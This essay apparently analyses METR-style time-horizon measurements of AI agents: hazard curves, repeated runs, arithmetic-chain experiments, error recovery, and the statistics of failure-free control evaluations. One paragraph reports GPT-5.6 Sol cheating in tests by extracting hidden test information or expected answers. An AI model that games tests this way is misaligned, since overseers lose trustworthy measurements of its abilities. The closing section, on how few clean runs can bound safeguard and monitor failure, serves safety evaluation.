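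That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the models attempted largely the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they could complete. If the short tasks in the suite are hard for their length, every model's estimated shape will be too low. Errors in the human times can also flatten the curve, because they place tasks of different true lengths at the same point. Whether the hazard falls within a single task is a separate question that requires data on when runs fail.

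Ord also found the result for Claude Opus 4.5 puzzling. The model had a very long 50% horizon but an average 80% horizon, which should mean a low shape parameter, like that of humans. Hamilton instead estimated that its shape was similar to other agents' and its overall hazard similar to people's. Ord suspects that there is too little data to estimate any single model's shape well.

### Three curves for the same agent

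The choice of curve has little effect near the 50% horizon but a large effect far from it. The table shows a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The Weibull and logistic curves also share an 80% horizon of two hours, which requires a Weibull shape of 0.70 and a logistic β of 0.86.

| Human task time | Constant hazard | Weibull | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
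| 10 minutes | 98.9% | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 32% | 36% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 16% | 23% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 3% | 12% |

A Weibull model with a falling hazard predicts more success on long tasks than a constant-hazard model does, and less on short ones. Under the Weibull model, the agent is more than twice as likely to complete a week's work, but more than three times as likely to fail a ten-minute task. The 99% horizon is nearly nine minutes under a constant hazard, about three minutes under the logistic curve and about a minute and a half under the Weibull.

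For very short tasks, the failure rate is close to (t/h)^β on the logistic curve and 0.69 × (t/h)^k on the Weibull curve. Because k is smaller than β, the Weibull failure rate falls more slowly as tasks get shorter. The two forecasts therefore move further apart with each extra nine of reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%.

The twofold gap at 99% arises when both curves pass through the same two points. Curves fitted separately to real data can differ even at 80%, and Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic one. Hamilton gives gaps of 10 and 100 times at still higher reliability, but the post labels both as 99.9%, so one of the labels must be wrong.

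The existing data can't settle which curve is right. The Weibull curve fit better for seven of 14 language models and the logistic curve for the other seven, while a combined analysis slightly favored the logistic. Ord leans towards the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

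METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because they would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and to time people on. Broken tasks would also matter more. If one task in a hundred has faulty scoring that always records a failure, even a perfect agent will score only 99%.

### METR's estimates in 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised 53 others (*Time Horizon 1.1*). The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's 50% horizon increased from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These agents had not changed, so most of the change in their horizons came from the choice of tasks and random variation between runs.

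The estimates have since risen quickly.

| AI model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first two rows are from January. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task suite.

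According to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, Mythos reached an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes. With a constant hazard, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would give an 80% horizon of more than five hours.

A horizon also depends on what counts as a failure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in its standard agent setup. In some runs, the model extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating. A cheating run doesn't show whether the agent could have completed the task honestly, so its honest result is missing. If agents cheat more on tasks they can't otherwise do, excluding cheating runs would overstate the horizon.

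METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), added more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The models did less well when the work required judgment. In one test they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

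At that pace, the choice of curve changes a forecast by months. If the three curves in the table keep their shapes, an agent's successors will reach 99% success on tasks as long as its current 50% horizon in about 22 months under a constant hazard, 28 months on the logistic curve and 31 months on the Weibull.

### Why the upper range is poorly measured

A 50% horizon is easiest to estimate when the suite has many tasks on both sides of it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. The leading models' horizons were in that range during 2025. In the larger suite, the shortage is among longer tasks instead.

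Suppose an agent completes half of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and would get the same result on each task if it tried again. The 95% interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from about 32% to 68%. On the logistic curve in the table, moving from 50% to either end of that interval changes the horizon by a factor of more than two. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, so the upper limits of 55 and 66 hours for the Claude models depend on extrapolating the assumed curve.

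Running the agents more often on the same tasks would add little information. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that an agent's runs at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The effective sample size therefore depends mainly on the number of tasks, just as it depends mainly on the number of prompts when each prompt is attempted repeatedly.

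The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. People completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the other 26 would take. If those estimates are all double the true times, a horizon in that range could be nearly double its true length.

On the two groups of longer tasks in the original suite, people succeeded in 286 of 558 timed attempts, and METR's measured task times average only those successes. If a person gives up after six hours, the attempt is a censored observation, and dropping it makes the task look shorter.

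In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated the effect of such problems. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

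### Equal multiples of time are unequal steps in difficulty

METR's plot shows horizons on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling takes up the same distance. Equal distances represent equal progress only if difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. METR's logistic curve relies on the same assumption.

Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption in an October 2026 reanalysis of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. In their simpler version, the log odds of success are

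ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂ t)

Here a is the AI model's ability, b is a slope that all models share, and f is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. Difficulty can rise at any rate as tasks get longer, but it cannot fall. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, allows related tasks to be similar, and accounts for repeated runs tending to agree.

The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

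Both versions predicted results on held-out tasks better than a METR-style logistic model did, on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the three curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis changes today's horizon estimates very little.

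Nguyen and Fithian's results do not overturn the trend. When they rescaled their estimates of each model's ability, the estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's plot may therefore be a good record of growing ability, even where the human minutes on its vertical axis are inaccurate.

The flat stretch is harder to accept under the survival reading. Taken literally, it means that agents fail early in a task, then hardly at all from minute 2 to minute 30, and then more often again. Neither a constant hazard nor a Weibull curve can produce that pattern. A more likely explanation is that the suite's 2-minute and 30-minute tasks happen to be about equally hard for AI. Kwa and colleagues had already found a jump in success rates at around one minute, where the suite changes from single-step questions to longer tasks from another collection.

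Nguyen and Fithian caution that the curve could be flat or steep again beyond the longest tasks in the 228-task suite. A rise in the horizon from one day to one week might then be a small improvement or a very large one, and we could not tell which from a straight-line fit.

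## Finding out how failure risk changes within a task

Hamilton and Ord both concluded from METR's data that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on. But METR's curve compares different tasks, each at a single length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve cannot support a claim about how hazard changes within a task, and works out which additional data could support one.

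How failure risk changes within a task affects how people should use agents. If the hazard rises, an operator should split long jobs or restart the agent from a checked intermediate result. If it falls, a run that has lasted an hour without failing is better left alone.

### Why one curve fits falling, constant and rising hazards

Differences between tasks, like differences between prompts, make the pooled hazard fall even if each task's hazard is constant. When METR's logistic curve has a slope β of 1 or less, some mixture of constant-hazard tasks reproduces it exactly. Zhao simulated such a mixture, with one run per task, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted shape was 0.53, which indicates a falling hazard, although no individual task had one.

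Rising hazards can produce the same curve. Zhao models the chance that an agent completes a task of human length t as

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale and k is the within-task Weibull shape. Z is the task's frailty, which varies between tasks but has the same distribution at every task length. Averaging p over all tasks of length t gives the success curve S(t). Zhao proves that some distribution of Z produces METR's curve from a within-task shape k if and only if k ≥ β. For a Weibull curve with fitted shape κ, the condition is k ≥ κ.

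In this model, differences between tasks can flatten the curve but never steepen it, so the curve gives only a lower bound on the within-task shape. A logistic slope of 0.8 rules out a within-task shape of 0.5, but is equally compatible with 0.8, 1 and 5. Hamilton's estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models mean only that the within-task shape is at least that high. More data of the same kind would not help, because even a perfectly measured curve of either type is compatible with a rising hazard.

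A logistic curve with β above 1 can rule out a falling hazard, but the horizons that Kwa and colleagues reported imply a β of 1 or less.

### What a second run adds

Suppose an agent attempts the same task twice, and the runs are independent once the task is fixed. The chance that both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)ᵏ) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)ᵏ)

This is the chance that a single run succeeds on a task that is 2^(1/k) times as long and has the same frailty. Averaged over tasks, it gives

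P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

With human time on a log scale, the two-run curve is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k doublings. If the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs carry as much risk as one two-hour run, so the shift is one doubling. If the hazard rises, the second hour of a run is riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs carry less risk than one two-hour run and the shift is less than one doubling.

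For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of two hours and a logistic slope of 0.8. If k is 1, the chance that both runs succeed on a two-hour task equals the single-run success rate at four hours, which is 1/(1 + 2^0.8), or 36%. If k is 2, it equals the single-run rate at two hours and 50 minutes, which is 43%. The table also includes the lowest shape the curve allows.

| Within-task shape k | Hazard within each task | Both runs succeed on a two-hour task | Length at which both succeed half the time |
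|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls | 33% | 50 minutes |
| 1 | constant | 36% | 60 minutes |
| 2 | rises | 43% | 85 minutes |

The single-run curve is identical in all three rows. If the hazard rises within tasks, the tasks must differ more from one another to produce such a flat curve, and runs of the same task then have the same outcome more often.

Agent researchers already measure this agreement. They use pass^k for the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, but here r will stand for the number of runs. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), τ-bench introduced this measure, and GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on its retail tasks but solved only 25% of those tasks in all eight runs. If every task had a 61% success rate, it would have solved 2% of them in all eight. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 39.6% of single runs on 32 easy operations research tasks and solved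 21.9% of the tasks in all three runs. If the tasks were equally hard, that second figure would have been 6%.

A single pass^r figure shows how much tasks differ, but not how the hazard changes within them. Measuring that change requires both the single-run and pass^r success curves over a range of task lengths, and *Beyond pass@1* argues for measuring pass^r by task duration. In Zhao's model, requiring all r runs to succeed shifts the success curve toward shorter tasks by a factor of r^(1/k). Zhao applies this to an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría (2026), who found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. The smaller factor corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises during a task.

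Runs of the same task that start together may not be independent, because they can share a server fault or a quirk of the setup. Their results would then agree for reasons unrelated to the task. This would lead the tester to overestimate how much tasks differ, and possibly to mistake a constant hazard for a rising one. Comparing runs from different batches removes the error from faults within a batch, but not from faults that affect every batch.

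The Weibull form matters less, because the shift is at least one doubling at every length for any hazard whose average up to time t never rises as t grows. So if the logistic curve fits, a shift clearly below one doubling is evidence against a falling hazard.

### The prefix assumption

Reading k as the shape of the hazard within a task requires the prefix assumption, that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 45% of 48-step tasks. Under the prefix assumption, it gets through the first half of a long task 90% of the time and then through the second half only 50% of the time, so the hazard rises steeply. Without that assumption, it might get through each half of a long task 67% of the time. The hazard would then be constant within the long task, and every step would be harder than in a short task.

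End-of-task results are the same in both cases. Zhao proves that if the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, a single survival curve can always be drawn through those chances, as if every short task were the beginning of a longer one. No statistical method can then detect from these results that the early steps have become harder.

A few results would contradict the prefix assumption, the simplest being a higher success rate on longer tasks. Repeated runs of each task can reveal another. Suppose the agent always solves half of the short tasks and never solves the other half, but has a 50% chance on every long task. The average success rate is the same at both lengths, so the prefix assumption implies the same mix of easy and hard tasks at both lengths, but the mixes differ. The most plausible violation, in which early steps are harder in longer tasks, usually produces none of these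 results.

### Four experiments with the same steps at two lengths

Zhao tested the assumption on a chain of small calculations. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists, a and b. Each step multiplies the previous result by the next entry in a and adds the next entry in b:

xₙ = aₙ × xₙ₋₁ + bₙ

For example, if the starting number is 2 and the entries are 3 and 1, the first result is 7. Every result is between 0 and 9. A 24-step task is the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, with the same numbers, so a program can check whether the model gets the same steps right in both.

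Zhao preregistered the four experiments by recording the hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results, but only in dated files, not with an outside registry. Each experiment used 100 new tasks, with eight runs of each task at each length. Three of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reasoning switched on.

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs (87%) got the first 24 steps right when the task had 24 steps, but 573 of 800 (72%) did when it had 48. Accuracy was lower in the longer version for 65 of the 100 tasks and higher for 17. The gaps in the later experiments were in the same direction.

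| Experiment | Model | Task lengths | Loss of accuracy on shared steps, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Breakdown by cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Second model family | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

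Zhao doubled the task lengths for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, because it made no mistakes in the first 24 steps during calibration, so its larger gap does not mean it is the weaker model. Part of the gap came from the longest runs, where 69 of 800 gave no readable answer. Even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the gap would be at least 22.8 points.

For Qwen with the recommended settings, almost all of the extra errors came late in the shared part. On steps 19 to 24, the failure rate was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. There was no detectable difference over the first six steps.

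A longer task also has longer lists in its prompt. To separate the effect of list length from that of the work requested, Zhao gave the model lists of 48 entries but asked for only the first 24 results. On Qwen, the longer lists alone accounted for a drop of 11.5 points. This is more than the whole 9.5-point gap because an added instruction to stop early seemed to help slightly. Asking for 48 results instead of 24 accounted for only another 1.3 points, which could be chance. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 of the 31.5 points (about 54%), and asking for more results accounted for another 11.4.

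The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen's prompt, far fewer than researchers usually associate with long-context problems. They also led the model to write 1.42 times as much, so the experiment can't separate errors in finding the right list entry from errors in a longer chain of reasoning.

A stronger model may have a related weakness. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports that models, including Claude Opus 5, make substantially more errors when one prompt combines several tasks they can solve separately. They also use fewer tokens on each task, as if they had a limited budget. That explanation does not fit Zhao's chain, where Qwen's output per step rose from 144 tokens to 195 as the task doubled in length.

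The experiments also measured the hazard within a run, which requires no prefix assumption. If the average hazard never rises, a model with an 80% chance of getting the first 24 steps right should have at least a 64% chance of getting all 48 right. In the pilot, the share of fully correct 48-step runs was 49.5 percentage points below the corresponding minimum. The share was also below the minimum in every other experiment, by 13.2 points on gpt-oss-20b. The hazard therefore rises within a run for at least some of these tasks, but not necessarily for most of them or at every step.

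Both effects were present, so end-of-task results exaggerated the rise. When Zhao analyzed one of the Qwen datasets using only final outcomes, the estimated shape was 7.5, compared with 4.2 using checkpoints within the 48-step runs. Zhao does not rely on the size of this difference, because the end-of-task estimate can be biased upward. But that estimate was clearly higher in all five such comparisons, which happened in only one of 240 simulations where the prefix assumption held.

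The experiments used small models doing artificial arithmetic without tools. They show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not that it fails for METR's tasks. Whether it does depends partly on whether tasks that take people longer also give the agent more to read at the start.

### METR's data with repeated runs

METR ran its agents several times on each task, so Zhao could apply the two-run method to both public releases, the older with 170 tasks and the newer with 228. The conclusions assume that the logistic curve fits, that the spread of difficulty doesn't change with task length, that runs are independent, and that METR's choice of what to rerun was unrelated to the outcomes. Interpreting k as a measure of how failure risk changes within a task also requires the prefix assumption.

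Under these conditions, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. Across more than 600 combinations of model and data selection, no 95% interval for k was entirely below 1. This does not prove that the hazard never falls, and the combinations are far from 600 independent tests because they share so much data.

There was some evidence of a rising hazard for leading models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table shows how many of these models had an interval for k entirely above 1.

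| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed on people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | not available | 0 of 6 |

For GPT-5, the estimate of k was about 3.7 in the older release and 2.2 in the newer one. The evidence in the newer release disappears when the analysis uses only human-timed tasks or only tasks with estimated times. The smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all eligible models in the newer release, the median k was about 1.5 with all tasks, 1.3 with human-timed tasks and 1.0 with tasks with estimated times. Zhao could not determine whether this difference came from different kinds of tasks in the two groups or from errors in the human times.

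If longer tasks in METR's suite have harder early steps, as in the arithmetic experiments, the true within-task shape parameter k is lower than these estimates. An estimate above 1 could then simply mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than in proportion to human time. Zhao cites an anonymous paper under review that also found values of k above 1 in METR's data after allowing for differences between tasks, but that finding depends on a similar assumption.

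### Errors that lead to more errors

Studies that check every step can observe the hazard directly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total of the numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

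To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models lost less accuracy from length, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

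Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents reason this way, so the effect may be weaker in them. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, but such judgments are subjective.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on repetitive tasks such as shifting every letter of a string by one. As the tasks got longer, success fell faster than a constant error rate would predict for all 19 combinations of model and task. But the study compared whole strings of different lengths and put ten problems in each prompt, so longer strings also meant a much longer prompt. As in Zhao's experiments, each letter may simply have been harder in a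 longer string.

One part of a task can become riskier while another doesn't. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) describes a 400-step bookkeeping task in which Qwen3-8B numbered each record, added two figures and flagged any record it had seen before. The hazard of misjudging whether a record was a repeat rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it, while the numbering had no errors in 8,000 steps. The model didn't get worse at recognizing records it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. The rise came from repeats of much older records, which could only occur late in the task, and from new records that it mistook for old ones. Much of the rising hazard therefore reflects harder steps and a growing number of earlier records to confuse with the current one.

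Serval also tested what happens after an error by adding ten to the record number in the model's own history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When an exact reminder of the correct number came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

Evidence from realistic agents is harder to interpret, because difficult tasks produce both early and late errors. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, reduced this problem by comparing runs of the same model on the same task, using 515 cases in which some of three runs succeeded and others failed. Lee counted a tool as unusual if half or fewer of the successful runs on that task used it. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be to an unusual tool. Each such call may not cause the next, since an agent that has chosen a different approach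 would produce the same clustering.

Lee found no detectable difference between the first halves of successful and failed runs, but Wang and colleagues found that faults typically arise less than a fifth of the way through a failed run. Both findings can be true because an agent can adopt a false belief early and keep using the usual tools for some time.

### How often agents recover

Many errors never lead to failure. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), annotators marked 17.4% of segments in failed runs as errors, but also 6.3% of segments in successful runs. A survival curve for the first error can therefore fall much faster than one for task failure.

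In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 1,403 errors by agents working on websites and desktop applications. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help. On desktop tasks, the recovery rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On web tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 recovered from 32.8% of its errors.

The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but these medians exclude errors the agents never corrected. If those errors are included and counted as permanent, the desktop median falls among the slowest tenth of the recorded recovery times, which ran up to 78 steps. The agents also had less time to recover from errors near the end of a run, so Duan and colleagues' recovery rates are probably somewhat low.

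Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably explain part of this difference. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of other types. Having a corrected mistake in the history may help an agent, although uncorrected mistakes did harm in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

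Agents recover from mistakes more reliably when they get an explicit error message. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors such as a rejected building site, but they struggled to complete preparations when no error message prompted them. Hu and colleagues studied mistakes that agents had already failed to undo, and found that no agent recovered from a planning mistake without a hint. Evidence of a mistake is often available even without an error message. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

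A delay between an error and the failure it causes can by itself make the failure hazard rise. Wang and colleagues illustrate recovery with a model in which a clean run has a 3% chance of an error at each step, and a run with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of failing. A clean run cannot fail at its first step because it must make an error first. Without recovery, the hazard then climbs from zero towards 3% per step as more of the surviving runs carry errors, and about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, the hazard levels off at about 0.5% and roughly 60% survive. The chance of a new error never changes, so an analyst who timed first errors instead of failures in the same runs would see a constant hazard.

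### Repeated runs, checkpoints and two lengths

A benchmark can test these explanations if it records more than the final result.

| What the tester records | What it can show |
|---|---|
| One final result per task | A lower limit on k, under the prefix assumption |
| Several final results per task | An estimate of k, under the prefix assumption |
| Repeated runs with checkpoints halfway and at the end | Whether the hazard rises within runs of that length |
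| The same checkpoint in comparable tasks of two lengths | Whether early steps are harder in longer tasks on average |
| The same checkpoint in the same task at two lengths | Whether this holds for individual tasks |

The tester should choose the checkpoints and lengths in advance and start runs of the same task at different times. For each task, the tester subtracts the share of long runs that are correct at the checkpoint from the share of short runs that are correct there. If length has no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. Flipping the signs at random many times therefore shows how often chance would produce an average difference as large as the observed one. The test is exact even for small samples if the runs are independent.

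Zhao's basic comparison took 1,600 runs, eight for each of 100 tasks at each of two lengths. Running each task at only one length can also work. When Zhao kept the short runs for a random half of the tasks and the long runs for the other half, the difference was still significant in all 200 such splits of one experiment and in 76% of the splits of another.

The tester could give a realistic agent a workbook with ten sheets and ask it to correct either the first five or all ten. The input is the same size in both versions, so a difference in results on the first five sheets would come from the amount of work requested. Agents may work through the sheets in any order, so the tester should check the first five when the agent declares them finished, rather than after a fixed number of actions.

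Checkpoints can also reduce the risk. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct 24th value and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate for each group of six steps returned to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. An operator could restart an agent in the same way, but only from a verified intermediate result.

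## Failure-free records and control evaluations

Tests for the most serious harms often end without any failures. Developers hope for this result from a control evaluation, which tests whether safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. The event is serious harm that nobody stops in time, and the clock usually counts runs, each a complete task. If no run ends in harm, every run is censored and the estimated survival curve stays at 1. The analyst then has to work out how high the failure rate could be with no failures recorded.

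### The rule of three

Suppose every run independently has the same probability p of ending in harm. The chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. To claim with the same confidence that fewer than one run in a million causes harm, a developer needs about three million clean runs. A single failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 4.7 million runs in total, with no second failure.

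Systems that are safer than the claim requires can easily fail such a test. A system that causes harm once in two million runs is twice as safe as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing three million runs without a failure. Even a system ten times as safe as required would fail about one test in four.

The bound also applies to a single run, but a deployment may involve millions. To be 95% confident that the chance of any harm during the whole deployment is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 times as many clean test runs as the deployment will have. No developer can complete that many runs before launching a widely used product.

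### Limits known since the 1990s

Aviation engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. If the hazard is constant, a system that just meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Engineers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

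Repairing bugs as they appear does not solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input was 98% after testers removed the first bug and 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli also reject the shortcut of combining several programs and multiplying their failure rates, because nobody can show by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates. The same objection applies to layers of AI safeguards. If two monitors each miss 1% of harmful actions, together they miss one in 10,000 only if their misses are independent. Testing that figure directly would take about 30,000 harmful actions, none of them missed by both monitors.

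Systems that act rarely and are quick to test are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that handles one input a month could be tested to the aviation target in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. AI models come closer to this exception when each test is a short reply. Davidov and colleagues generated about 30 million completions for their experiment with Llama. But if each run takes an agent an hour, three million runs would take one agent 342 years, or a thousand agents working in parallel about four months.

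Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which updates an assessor's initial beliefs as evidence arrives. Consider an assessor who initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure. The probability of another u hours without one is

t / (t + u)

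After a period of failure-free operation, an assessor should give only even odds that the system will run for as long again without failure. Even odds on a further billion hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their work was prompted by a requirement of fewer than one failure per billion hours or cycles in some safety-critical systems. They found that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, raised the reliability that an assessor could justify, but not enough to meet that requirement.

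### How driverless cars built up exposure

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. About 1.1 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. They estimated that the distance needed ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim, which would have taken the fleets of the time decades or centuries to drive.

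Counting a more frequent event shortens the test. Bishop (2016) replied to the study on a mailing list, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, and suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. About a million crash-free miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. Bishop argued that seat belts and airbags would still keep many crashes from becoming fatal, whoever was driving.

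Driverless cars have since covered enough miles to test some of these claims. By January 2025, cars run by the US company Waymo had travelled 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers over the same distance. That distance is more than 50 times Bishop's million miles, but about a fifth of the 275 million needed to test a claim about deaths.

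Waymo could gather these miles because US states let its cars carry passengers before anyone had established how often they would cause deaths, and because society tolerates occasional crashes. AI developers can collect similar records for frequent and reversible harms, such as deleted files, but those records are harder to use as evidence about catastrophes. A car's minor and fatal crashes often have the same causes, but an agent that deletes files by mistake may have little in common with one that deliberately causes serious harm.

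### How prior evidence can help

An assessor usually starts with some information. For example, engineers may have proved part of a system correct or removed the physical means of causing a failure. Conservative Bayesian inference uses such evidence without requiring a complete set of prior beliefs. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it.

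Suppose an assessor has a justified confidence θ that a safeguard never fails, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails in fewer than one run in a million. The most pessimistic assumption is that, if the safeguard can fail, its failure rate is only just above that limit, where it is hardest to distinguish from a perfect one. After n clean runs, the assessor's confidence is at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−n/1,000,000))

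| Initial confidence that the safeguard never fails | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |

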